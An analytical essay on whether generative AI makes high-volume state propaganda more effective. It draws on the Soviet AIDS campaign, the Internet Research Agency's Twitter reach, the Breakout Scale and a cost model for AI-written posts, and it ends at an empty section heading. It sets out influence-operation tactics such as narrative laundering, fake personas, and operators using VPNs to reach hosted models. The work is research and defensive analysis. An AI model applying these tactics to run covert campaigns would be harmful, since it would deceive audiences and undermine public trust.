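# Does generative AI strengthen or weaken high-volume state propaganda?

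## High-volume state propaganda and how to tell whether AI strengthens it

Governments have long tried to shape what people believe, at home and abroad, and some do it by publishing thousands of messages through many outlets at once, with little concern for whether the messages are true or consistent with one another. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or video on request, has made such messages very cheap to produce, and propagandists in several countries have adopted it. Their campaigns do not necessarily work better as a result, because a campaign's output and its effect can change independently. Outsiders can count the output fairly easily, but they have much more trouble observing the effect on anyone's beliefs or actions.

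Most of the campaigns discussed here are influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses much the same definition. The Atlantic Council (2021) uses a wider one that includes any state-backed effort to influence an audience in the state's interest, secret or not. The narrower definition is more useful for this question because hiding costs money (fake accounts, invented people, cover stories) and gives the operator something to lose if exposed.

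The Soviet Union called its covert political work "active measures", a term that covered forgeries, planted stories and front groups. Open state media such as the Russian broadcaster RT are different, because viewers who know the outlet is Russian can discount what it reports. Russia also uses dozens of proxy news sites that carry similar messages but hide or play down their link to Russia, which makes them much more like active measures. Hiding the link seems to help. RAND's *Russian Propaganda Hits Its Mark* (2020) summarises a randomised trial with more than 1,500 Facebook users, in which researchers showed people memes that Russia had used in 2016. Users were less likely to "like" a post once they learned that it was part of a foreign campaign.

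### The firehose of falsehood

The high-volume style got its usual name from two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Paul and Matthews (2016), in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, gave Russian propaganda four distinctive features:

1. It is high-volume and multichannel.
2. It is rapid, continuous and repetitive.
3. It makes no commitment to objective reality.
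4. It makes no commitment to consistency.

The third and fourth were puzzling because Western doctrine on persuasion held that communicators need to be truthful and consistent. Paul and Matthews searched the psychology literature for reasons the style might work anyway.

Their main evidence that volume makes propaganda more persuasive is a set of experiments from the 1980s by psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty. People found a message more persuasive when it came from several sources than from one, especially when the sources gave different arguments for the same conclusion. The proposed reason is that people assume separate sources have separate perspectives, so each is worth considering. Other studies found that readers with little interest in a subject can be swayed more by the number of arguments than by their quality.

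Speed matters because people tend to accept the first account they hear of an event and to favour it over later accounts that conflict with it. A propagandist who does not check facts can usually give that first account. Repetition then makes it familiar, and people rate a statement as more believable when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Why Propaganda Works (The “Illusory Truth Effect”)*, the psychologist Lisa Fazio gave Epstein an example. Most people know that the pleated skirt Scottish men wear is a kilt. After being told twice that it is a sari, most will still think the statement false, but they will give it a slightly higher chance of being true. The effect therefore extends to claims that people know enough to reject, though it is small in this example.

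People often judge credibility by surface cues, so they may believe falsehoods in a programme that looks like a news broadcast. Falsehoods also gain credibility through what psychologists call the sleeper effect, in which people remember a claim but forget that it came from a source they distrusted.

The argument about inconsistency is the weakest of the four. Paul and Matthews cite evidence that contradictions hurt when an audience scrutinises messages from a single source. They also cite experiments in which a source that changed its position seemed to have thought harder about the issue. They suggest that the benefits of using many channels and looking professional may offset the harm from inconsistency, but acknowledge that they do not know how contradictions add up for one prominent person, such as Vladimir Putin.

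Experiments have shown the effects of multiple sources, repetition and forgotten sources, but the claim that these effects explain the success of Russian campaigns is an inference. The RAND paper is suitably careful, saying that Russia "seems to have enjoyed some success" and that the model has "the potential" to be highly effective. The experiments it draws on were about persuasion in general. *Blurring the Source*, a later paper on how propaganda obscures its origins, points out that much of the experimental work on misinformation and memory uses single headlines, word lists or doctored photographs, stripped of context. The claim that high volume uses up an audience's attention and drowns out competing messages matters a great deal here. It is plausible, but Paul and Matthews cite no study for it and rely on common sense.

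The 2020 Facebook trial is more realistic because it used real propaganda, and it found strong partisan reactions. But the researchers put the memes in front of people, which a real operation has to do itself.

### What the propagandist wants

Whether a campaign works depends on what it is for, and high-volume campaigns can have at least three aims.

The obvious aim of propaganda is to persuade. A campaign with this aim succeeds if more people believe a particular claim, or act on it, than would have done otherwise. It needs credible messages and has reason to avoid contradicting itself.

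A campaign may instead try to distract people or crowd out an unwelcome story. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, Russian sources offered a string of incompatible explanations. In RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), Christopher Paul compared this to a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that aircraft release to confuse radar. The campaign succeeds if people spend less time on the accurate account or never come across it, even if nobody believes any of the explanations. A survey that asked people which explanation they believed would not detect this effect.

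The last aim is to make people doubt everything. Paul summed this up as "A falling tide sinks all boats," meaning that if most sources deserve suspicion, people will discount the few good ones too. Propaganda achieves this aim when people trust *accurate* sources less. A clumsy fake might work nearly as well as a good one, and even exposing a fake might add to the doubt.

With this list of aims, an analyst who finds that a campaign persuaded nobody can always say it was only meant to sow confusion, and if nobody seems confused, that it was meant to sow distrust. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a campaign aimed at distrust, there should be evidence that it caused trust to fall. Outsiders also rarely know a campaign's aim. Paul himself said it was unclear what Russia had hoped to accomplish by meddling in the 2016 American election.

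### Five steps and a budget

Whatever its aim, an operation has to get through five steps: making content, posting it, getting it seen, getting it believed, and changing what people do. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposes a similar but more detailed model, which follows an operation phase by phase so that defenders can find places to disrupt it. The five steps here are meant to locate where AI makes a difference.

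AI *strengthens* a campaign if the campaign gets more effect for the same money, and *weakens* it if it gets less. For a campaign that wants to persuade people to do something, the effect is roughly a product:

people moved = messages × real readers per message × share of readers who believe × share of believers who act

Take an invented example. An operation publishes 10,000 posts, each reaches 50 real people, one reader in a thousand comes to believe the claim, and one believer in ten acts on it. That makes 50 people. Now suppose AI lets the operation publish 100,000 posts on the same budget. If each post still reaches 50 people, the result is 500. If the audience per post falls to five, because the same few followers now see ten times as many posts, the result is 50 again and the extra output has bought nothing. If readers also find the posts half as believable, it is 25, and AI has weakened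 the campaign while its output rose tenfold. (For a campaign that wants to crowd out a story, the quantity to watch is its share of what people see on the subject. This too depends on readers.)

AI most obviously changes the first term in that product. According to the RAND paper, a former Russian troll, a person paid to post comments under false names, described a quota of 135 comments of at least 200 characters in a 12-hour shift, or about one every five minutes. A language model can write that many comments in minutes, but that doesn't mean anyone will read them.

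The best argument that volume still matters is that propaganda may work like a lottery. Nearly all posts fail, but one that a politician or a newspaper picks up can reach millions. If each post has a one in 10,000 chance of being picked up, an operation with 1,000 posts has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, and an operation with 10,000 posts has about a 63 per cent chance. On this view, being able to produce posts easily is valuable even if the typical post has no readers. However, the calculation assumes that the chance per post stays the same as the number of posts grows, and that each post succeeds or fails independently. If an operation fails because it has no real followers, or because platforms recognise its accounts, more posts from the same accounts will mostly fail for the same reason.

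SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can only be assessed rigorously as a change in behaviour, measured against what would probably have happened without the campaign. Views, shares and follower counts are intermediate measures. That standard is right, but very few published cases meet it. Most of the evidence covers nothing beyond the third step, getting seen, so conclusions about belief and behaviour have to be weaker.

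### The AI systems involved

A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to come next, using billions of internal numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training on an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. On request, it can write twenty different comments on a news story in the voice of an annoyed pensioner, and do the same in another language. Related systems generate pictures, voices and video.

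Whether a developer can stop propagandists from using its model depends largely on where the model runs. Users reach a hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, through the developer's servers, so the developer can examine their requests and close their accounts. OpenAI does not offer its service in Russia, but the operators in the case it described in August 2026 got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI noticed them and banned them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately. No company sees the requests, and there is no account to ban. This skews the evidence, because AI companies' reports describe propagandists who were caught using hosted models. Those who run their own models appear in these reports only if they also use a hosted one.

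Chatbots also matter because people get information from them. A chatbot can answer from its weights alone, and the answer then reflects the text it was trained on. Many chatbots also search the web. The software turns the user's question into search queries and copies passages from some of the resulting pages into the model's input. The model then writes an answer from those passages and its training, often with links. The quality of the answer depends heavily on which pages the search returns. On a subject that few reliable sites cover, the results may include a propaganda site, whose claims can then reach a person who has never visited it. A page with almost no human readers could therefore have an effect that a count of its visitors would miss.

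### How AI could make propaganda weaker

AI could hurt propagandists in at least three ways, though people usually discuss it as something that helps them.

AI can also improve defences against propaganda. Platforms and researchers can use it to find fake accounts and check claims. Operators who use hosted models also risk being exposed by the provider, a risk they did not have when a clerk wrote the posts. OpenAI's August 2026 investigation started from some AI-generated social media posts and exposed a more expensive part of the operation, a sham institute called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's models had not written the institute's articles. In a sample of 36, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

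Attention is also limited. Advertisers, political parties, hobbyists and rival governments all have the same AI tools, but people have no more time to read. If everyone publishes ten times as much, a propagandist who does the same gains no larger share of attention. This saturation hurts campaigns meant to persuade, but it may do less harm to those meant to bury a story, since their aim is to flood the topic.

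Finally, readers who learn that anyone can fabricate an article or a video may turn to sources they already trust. Fake newspapers and invented experts would suffer most, because they have no established reputation. But readers could instead become suspicious of every source, including the BBC, and propagandists who want general distrust would then get it without extra effort. Researchers would need to measure which of these happens, and the answer may well differ between countries.

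### Measuring how far an operation spreads

The most widely used measure for the third step is the Breakout Scale, devised by the investigator Ben Nimmo and set out in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020). It measures how many platforms an operation is on and how many communities it reaches. Nimmo gave examples of all six categories in a chapter of a Carnegie Endowment handbook by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022).

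| Category | What puts an operation there | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays on one platform and in one community | Twitter bots post the same message and retweet one another, and nobody else joins in |
| Two | It is on several platforms but stays in one community, or reaches several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually with no response from real users |
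| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | Influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up posts by Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat its material uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presented trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
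| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence | Pakistan summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had run |

Nimmo says the scale measures potential impact, so an operation that many people see has not necessarily succeeded, though one that nobody sees has failed. The categories also fit single moments better than whole campaigns. Secondary Infektion spent nearly all its life in Category Two and jumped once to Category Five, with a leak of trade documents rather than its usual forgeries. This counts somewhat against the lottery view, since the material that reached Category Five was of a different kind from the rest.

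*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but works poorly for those that don't need a large audience, such as fake personas that build relationships inside a community. The scale would also be hard to apply to a chatbot that passes on a false claim to one user at a time. Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact* compared a number of frameworks and found that they use different terms, such as "effect", "degree" and "effectiveness".

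Despite those limits, OpenAI's ratings of the operations it caught are informative. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five, in May 2024, scored above 2. The sham institute of August 2026 reached the lower end of 3. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America at 5 and an Iranian one at 4, its first high-impact cases.

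The Russian case does not fit well with reading this as a rise driven by AI. Much of what the Russian front organisation published appeared to be original research by local staff who did not know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The official denials that Johnson describes answered particular fakes, such as an audio clip about a water shut-off in La Paz. AI may well have helped with those, but a handful of targeted fabrications is not high-volume propaganda. Two earlier operations also reached a 5 without generative AI, both before ChatGPT existed: Secondary Infektion in 2019, and Spamouflage when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers.

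## Two campaigns before generative AI: the Soviet AIDS story and the Internet Research Agency

Two campaigns in which people did all the work give a baseline for judging how AI changes what propaganda requires and achieves. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spent years spreading a single story, that the United States had made the AIDS virus. In the months before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posted about many subjects on American social media. Historians know a fair amount about how the first campaign worked but little about how many people it persuaded. Researchers have measured the second campaign's audience much more closely.

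### A letter to a Delhi newspaper

In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi, printed an anonymous letter under a headline warning that AIDS might invade India. The writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, alleged that experts at Fort Detrick, a US Army research site in Maryland, had developed the disease as a biological weapon, using viruses that government scientists had gathered in Africa and Latin America. Pakistan was to be the next testing ground. Doctors had first described AIDS only two years earlier, and its origin was still an open question. (HIV in fact descends from viruses of African apes and monkeys.)

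No known document proves that the KGB, the Soviet security service, wrote the letter, but the circumstantial case is strong. In the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, the historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring call *Patriot* a known front for KGB disinformation. The US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) says that some of the letter's other accusations, such as one about a secret mosquito-breeding laboratory in Lahore, resembled stories Soviet newspapers had published a few months earlier.

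According to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), the letter was meant to stir up anti-American feeling in India but did not get the intended reaction. Nothing more happened for 27 months, until the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the charges on 30 October 1985. It credited *Patriot* but left out the date, which made the old letter look new. When an American diplomat asked the editor of *Patriot* about it, the editor could not recall printing anything like it. The Soviet embassy in Bangladesh then supplied the date.

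By then the KGB had organised a proper campaign. On 7 September 1985 it told Bulgarian intelligence by telegram that it was taking measures to persuade people abroad that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments that "spun out of control", and it asked for help. Nehring found the telegram in a Bulgarian archive. It is the earliest firm evidence of the campaign, since the KGB has never opened its foreign intelligence files to researchers.

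The second attempt went much better. CNA's *Coming in from the Cold*, a podcast from an American research organisation, reports that the story had run in 12 other countries by the end of 1985, and links its success to the spread of AIDS, which left people desperate for an explanation. Bailey (1987), in *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation*, found that major newspapers in more than 50 countries had carried it by April 1987. Lewis, in *What a Soviet AIDS campaign tells us about disinformation strategies*, puts the total at 80 countries. These totals treat every appearance alike, whatever its prominence. Australia's entry includes a brief item on page 4 of the *Canberra Times*, which attributed the claim to a Soviet military bulletin and named the Soviet news agency TASS as its source.

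### How the story travelled

The US State Department traced one version of the story through six outlets in about three and a half months:

1. On 26 October 1986 London's *Sunday Express* interviewed Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin who said that scientists had created the virus at Fort Detrick.
2. On 14 November a Spanish magazine ran excerpts, although two other British newspapers had already refuted Segal's arguments.
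3. On 1 February 1987 the Argentine daily *Diario Popular* took the story from the Spanish magazine.
4. Around 7 February TASS picked it up and presented the Argentine paper as the source.
5. On 7 February a Nigerian newspaper and the Sudanese news agency both carried the TASS item.

Narrative laundering means passing an invented story through seemingly independent outlets until its origin is no longer visible. Only one outlet in this chain was Soviet, and the others ran the story unpaid. Corrections did appear, often within days, but they were not printed in the next country the story reached. *Diario Popular* published a retraction on 7 February, the same day readers in Nigeria were getting the story with a Buenos Aires dateline.

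The Soviet part of the chain depended on a large and expensive organisation. The Soviet agencies TASS and Novosti had bureaus in 66 and 47 developing countries respectively. Many newspapers there could not afford Western news services and took Soviet ones. Some, including *Patriot*, printed Soviet material for cash, and Soviet officials also paid individual journalists to place stories. Very little of the expense went on writing. Soviet media carried the AIDS story at least 32 times in the first half of 1987, or a little over once a week.

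The campaign also needed people who understood local grievances. The Delhi letter played on India's fear of Pakistan. In countries with American bases, the story shifted to infected soldiers, and Bulgarian and Czechoslovak intelligence helped spread leaflets around the bases. In Africa, many journalists and politicians resented the Western hypothesis that AIDS had started there, and the story of an American origin gave them an alternative.

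Much of the campaign's help came from people the KGB had not recruited. In 1983, some gay Americans were already accusing their government of creating the AIDS virus, and the KGB took over such rumours and added the claim that the virus was made at Fort Detrick. According to Geissler and Sprinkle's *Disinformation squared*, John Seale, a British specialist in sexually transmitted disease, read the articles in *Literaturnaya Gazeta* and began to think that the virus might be man-made. Moscow Radio then broadcast his suspicion as a British doctor's conclusion.

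Soviet media were also inconsistent. Five weeks after the *Literaturnaya Gazeta* article, the country's leading AIDS expert, Viktor Zhdanov, told another Soviet publication that the disease was probably native to central Africa. When he was asked in 1986 whether the Americans had developed the virus, he replied, "Perhaps it was the Martians." The story still spread, which fits the suggestion in the RAND paper that contradictions need not ruin a campaign, though it may only mean that foreign readers did not follow the Moscow press.

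### What the East Germans contributed

Segal made the story look scientific. He and his wife Lilli, also a scientist, argued in a 52-page report that American researchers had created HIV in 1977 by splicing together a sheep virus and a human leukaemia virus. This was impossible in 1977, because scientists did not clone and sequence those two viruses until the 1980s. Researchers also found HIV antibodies in blood taken in Africa in 1956. A brochure of the Segals' work nevertheless circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare in 1986, and journalists from across Africa reported on it.

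Historians disagree about how far the Stasi, East Germany's security service, was behind the AIDS story. *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (Boghardt, 2009), an influential article in a CIA journal, helped to popularise the codename "Operation Infektion". The evidence for that name is testimony from Günter Bohnsack, a former Stasi officer whose office had no direct part in the campaign. In the files on AIDS, Selvage and Nehring found the operation named "Denver", but never "Infektion".

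In *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (The MIT Press Reader), Selvage argues that the Stasi's foreign branch played a central role alongside the KGB. In September 1986 the branch promised the Bulgarians a scientific study proving that AIDS was an American weapon, and the context makes clear that this was the Segals' report. A senior officer hinted that the Stasi had helped photocopy and distribute the Harare brochure. Stasi officers had registered one or both of the Segals as "contact persons" and advised Jakob on the study at least once, although nobody knows whether he took the advice.

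Geissler and Sprinkle think this gives the Stasi far too much credit. They found no Stasi document mentioning the story before 1986, by which time publications around the world had described it. In their account, Segal was an eccentric who acted on his own initiative, and the Stasi had trouble even keeping track of him. In *Were our critics right about the Stasi?*, Geissler and Sprinkle (2019) attribute the Stasi's efforts to three officers in one section and call those efforts "late, limited, inept, and inconsequential". They also report that a German appeal court found their earlier analysis persuasive in 2017. In that case, a filmmaker had sued over Selvage and Nehring's suggestion that the Stasi had helped to pay for a documentary featuring the Segals.

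Thomas Rid's *Active Measures* (2020), a history of such operations, falls somewhere between the two camps. According to pmjuul's review in *Playing Ourselves*, Rid describes the KGB and the Stasi as taking up existing conspiracy theories. But another review, the CIA's *Active Measures and Information Wars*, presents the East Germans as the most effective of Moscow's partner services, the reputation that Geissler and Sprinkle distrust.

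The dispute is hard to settle because the Stasi's foreign branch destroyed about 90 per cent of its files in 1989 and 1990. The lack of earlier documents is therefore weaker evidence than Geissler and Sprinkle suggest. The case for a central role also depends heavily on what Stasi officers told their Bulgarian colleagues, whom they had reason to impress. The surviving evidence supports a modest role of copying, distribution and some introductions to journalists. Whether Segal was recruited or came forward on his own affects estimates of the resources the campaign needed. If he acted alone, the KGB did not have to recruit its most useful contributor, and it could not have counted on finding another.

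### The disavowal, and the damage

American ambassadors and press officers wrote to individual newspapers and visited them to counter the story, and many printed retractions. In April 1987 the United States told Soviet health officials that the two countries could not work together on AIDS research while the campaign went on. The Soviet Union was by then registering AIDS cases, so this threat probably had some influence. Later that year Mikhail Gorbachev distanced the government from the story, and Lewis reports that he even apologised. In 1992 Russian intelligence acknowledged the KGB's part in the campaign.

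The campaign lasted more than four years, from the first letter to Gorbachev's retreat, and the story persisted after the disavowal. Selvage says that President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa and his health minister came to believe several conspiracy theories about AIDS, including the Fort Detrick one, and cites an estimate that the resulting delay in treatment contributed to as many as 300,000 extra deaths. Studies in the United States and South Africa have also linked belief in such theories to riskier sex and to avoiding HIV tests.

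If the KGB caused even a small part of this harm, its campaign had terrible consequences, but how much it caused is unknown. Mbeki picked up his ideas from the internet more than a decade later, home-grown theories had circulated from the start, and African-Americans had good reason for suspicion after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The KGB popularised the detail about Fort Detrick, so a mention of it helps show where a version of the story came from. But someone who believed that version might well have believed another without the KGB's help. The KGB's goal was also to make people think worse of the United States, not to cause deaths in South Africa, and no one seems to have measured whether people's views of the United States worsened.

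### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a St Petersburg company with close links to the Russian government. Its employees ran personas (fake online identities), many of which posed as Americans. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures usually quoted for the agency's work. A team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of the 2016 campaign, through 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. According to the American indictment of the agency, filed in February 2018, the wider project it belonged to had a monthly budget of more than 73 million roubles (over $1.25 million) by September 2016.

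These figures show that the agency was a substantial employer with a large payroll, but they are not a sound basis for working out what a single post cost. A staff of 400 producing 1,000 items a week would mean two or three items per person, far below what the former troll in the RAND paper had to write in a single shift, and the budget would come to nearly $300 per item. Most likely the staff and budget figures cover the whole enterprise, which also worked on Russian and other foreign audiences, while the output figure covers only part of what it published for Americans. According to the indictment, just over 80 employees were working on the American operation in July 2016.

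The 126 million figure also measures only potential reach. It counts Facebook users who could have seen the agency's material at some point over two years, and may include people who scrolled past one post in 2015.

### Who saw the tweets

The audience on Twitter is much better documented, thanks to *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users three times between April 2016 and the eve of the election, and asked them afterwards whether and how they had voted. With the respondents' permission, the researchers looked up which accounts each person followed and collected everything those accounts had posted over eight months, about 1.2 billion posts. They then searched these posts for ones from accounts that Twitter had identified as part of state campaigns,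 so they could compare what came into each person's feed with how that person's opinions changed.

The campaign reached many people, but most of the exposure fell on very few of them. The researchers estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds, but 1 per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. The study's totals imply that the other 90 per cent had about ten Russian posts each in their feeds over the eight months. In the last month of the campaign, when the agency was busiest, the average respondent's daily feed contained about 4 posts from Russian accounts, while the median respondent's contained none. The average daily feed also contained 35 posts from American politicians and 106 from national news media.

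The Russian posts also appeared most often in the feeds of people who probably didn't need persuading. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, and most of them were presumably going to vote for Donald Trump anyway.

Few people had chosen to follow the Russian accounts. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of exposures came through retweets, mainly by ordinary users. The agency, like the KGB before it, depended on outsiders to pass its material on. One per cent of its accounts produced 89 per cent of the Russian posts that appeared in respondents' feeds. This is roughly what one would expect on the lottery view of propaganda. But it could equally mean that a few skilled employees ran good accounts while everyone else filled quotas, in which case more accounts would mostly have added to the 99 per cent that hardly anyone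 saw. The study's data are consistent with both explanations.

### What happened to opinions and votes

Eady and colleagues asked respondents to place themselves on eight issues, such as a border wall with Mexico and tariffs on China, and on a scale of political ideology. They also asked where Trump and Hillary Clinton stood, to see whether respondents came to see the candidates as further apart. They then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their answers more between the first survey and the last. They found no meaningful relationship.

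A study may find no effect because it was too small to detect one, so the researchers also tested how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual unit for how much answers vary from person to person. Their estimates averaged around a twentieth of a standard deviation.

The results on voting were similar. The model's predicted vote for Trump was 0.18 percentage points lower with respondents' actual exposure than with none, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. The top of that range is about the same as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so any effect on a whole state's vote would have been much smaller than the effect on Twitter users.

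These findings are strong evidence against the idea that the agency's tweets swung the election, but they have real limits:

- The study covers only Twitter. It does not cover Facebook, where the agency may have reached more people, or the hacking and leaking of Democratic Party emails, which was a separate operation.
- "Exposure" means that a post came from an account the person followed, or that such an account passed it on. The researchers could not tell whether anyone read it.
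- Nobody assigned the posts at random. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers removes many differences between people, but not all of them, and the researchers say that they cannot confidently call their estimates causal.
- The results depend heavily on the most exposed. One per cent of this sample is 15 people, most likely strong Republicans. Had the agency reached undecided voters instead, the result might have been different.
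- The surveys asked about issues, candidates and votes. A campaign that made people trust elections or newspapers less would have left no trace in the answers.

### Agencies that grade their own work

The people who ran these campaigns often believed, or at least reported, that the campaigns were working. In 1987 the KGB told the Bulgarians that it had spread the AIDS story widely and that Segal's writings had "attained great renown". Reviewing *Active Measures* in *The Spectator*, Pomerantsev highlights Rid's warning that disinformation bosses exaggerate their successes as crassly as any publicist. They have good reason to exaggerate, because a propaganda department needs next year's budget, its superiors cannot easily check its results, and a thick folder of press cuttings looks like success. An output quota for trolls has the same fault, since it rewards the number of posts regardless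 of their effect.

Geissler and Sprinkle found that Stasi officers took credit for successes they had not achieved and in one case mistook a fiasco for a triumph. Agencies that fight propaganda overstate its success too, because they also have budgets to defend. The count of countries that ran the AIDS story came from an American official who wanted readers to take the threat seriously.

Rid allows that active measures can work. According to the CIA review, he thinks the AIDS story was probably the most successful one of the 1980s. Some operations have results that anyone can check. In 1972 the Stasi bribed two West German members of parliament to abstain in a confidence vote, and Chancellor Willy Brandt survived it. Pomerantsev points out that a long campaign that plays on existing divisions is much harder to assess, because its effects may build up slowly and mix with other influences.

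The AIDS story gives some support to this objection. If researchers had surveyed readers of *Patriot* eight months after the letter appeared, they would probably have found no effect and missed what came later. But the story took off after the KGB returned to it with far more resources, when a frightening epidemic had created an audience, not because the letter had gradually gained influence. The argument for slow effects would be more convincing if someone could show how eight months of ignored tweets change minds years later.

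Indirect effects are a more serious possibility. Eady and colleagues suggest that the agency may have had its greatest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. Years of argument over whether Russia had put Trump in the White House made people doubt the election, and may have made some of them readier to believe claims of fraud in 2020. This is plausible but remains a conjecture. A survey of who saw which tweet could not detect such an effect, because it would also reach people who had never seen one. Journalists, politicians and officials also spread most of the doubt, and they needed only to learn that the campaign existed, so more tweets would not obviously have produced proportionally more argument.

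### Which steps were expensive

The KGB spent little on making the content for its AIDS story. The campaign ran for years on one letter, some articles and a report by a retired professor who may have needed no encouragement. Most of the expense was in placing the story and getting it seen, which took news bureaus in dozens of countries, payments to editors and journalists, and help from allied services. To make the story believable, the KGB needed a credentialed scientist and a sense of what people in each country already suspected.

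The Internet Research Agency paid far less than the KGB to distribute its material, because the platforms were free and strangers retweeted it. It spent its payroll mainly on making content and posting it through personas. Most of that effort was wasted at the third step, because nearly all its accounts failed to find an audience, and no one has shown that it had much effect on the people it did reach. A language model could have done much of the agency's writing, but it would have saved the KGB very little.

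## What a language model saves a propagandist: a cost model

By early 2023 researchers were trying to work out how much a language model would save on the kind of writing that the Internet Research Agency had paid people to do. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a long forecast published two months after ChatGPT came out, drew on a workshop of 30 experts that OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown University had held in October 2021. It sorted the likely changes into actors, behaviour and content.

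"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" (2023) predicts changes in who runs propaganda campaigns, how they run them and what they publish. Cheaper text would attract more propagandists and favour firms that run campaigns for hire. Campaigns would get bigger, old tactics such as trying a message on one platform before using it on others would cost less, and some new tactics would appear, such as chatbots that argue with people one to one. Propagandists who know little of their target's language or culture would produce better writing. Their campaigns would also be harder to detect, because investigators often catch a campaign when its accounts paste identical text, and a model can word every post differently.

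Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident only that language models would be useful to influence operations, and thought it unclear how. Some of their most realistic evidence came from a field experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators. GPT-3 (an OpenAI model from 2020) wrote half of the emails and students wrote the other half. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics and equally often on others. But these emails already had readers, because legislators' offices, unlike Twitter users, read letters from strangers as part of their job.

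### Musser's model

The forecast included a short calculation of when a model pays for itself. Musser, one of its co-authors, expanded this later the same year in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), which estimated the cost of producing short social media posts with and without AI. The estimate leaves out accounts, distribution and persuasion. Musser warns that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its posts.

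| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| w | A writer's hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person can write in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can generate and review drafts than write posts | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Cost of running the model for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit | Left open |
| λ | Chance, per draft, that the model's provider detects the misuse | Left open |
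| P | Cost of getting back in after a detection | Half an hour to two hours of wages |

The ranges for wages and quotas come from job advertisements and news reports about the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z, an apparently related outfit where a reporter interviewed for a job in 2022. Musser drew values at random from these ranges 10,000 times and reported the average and spread of the results.

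Writing a post by hand costs w/L, which averages 44 cents and runs from 6 cents to $1.91. Running a model costs 2.4 cents at most. A campaign that posts whatever the model produces is therefore always cheaper than one that pays writers. Musser doubted that many operators would go that far in 2023, except perhaps when they only wanted to distract people, and assumed that a person would check every draft. Reviewing a draft costs w/(αL), and only a share p of the drafts are any use, so the machine is cheaper when

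(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Since IC is much smaller than wages, this simplifies to roughly α > 1/p. If people can review drafts four times as fast as they can write posts, about one draft in four has to be usable for the model to save money.

That is close to Musser's main result. On average, AI starts to save money once 25 per cent of its drafts are usable, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 51 per cent. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knew the value of α. Musser took its range from studies of programmers using AI to complete code, a different task from writing propaganda comments.

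The largest saving Musser reports is about $3 million, or just over two-thirds of the writing cost, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. This is for a campaign of 10 million posts with a model whose drafts are usable 75 per cent of the time. By the same formula, even a model whose drafts were always usable would save only about 75 per cent of the writing cost, because someone would still have to read every draft.

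Ten million posts is a realistic number for a state. Musser estimates from the size of the files Twitter released that accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, and accounts linked to Russia about 5 million. But $3 million is little money for a government. The project that included the Internet Research Agency had a budget of that size every two and a half months.

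### Monitoring, and the choice of model

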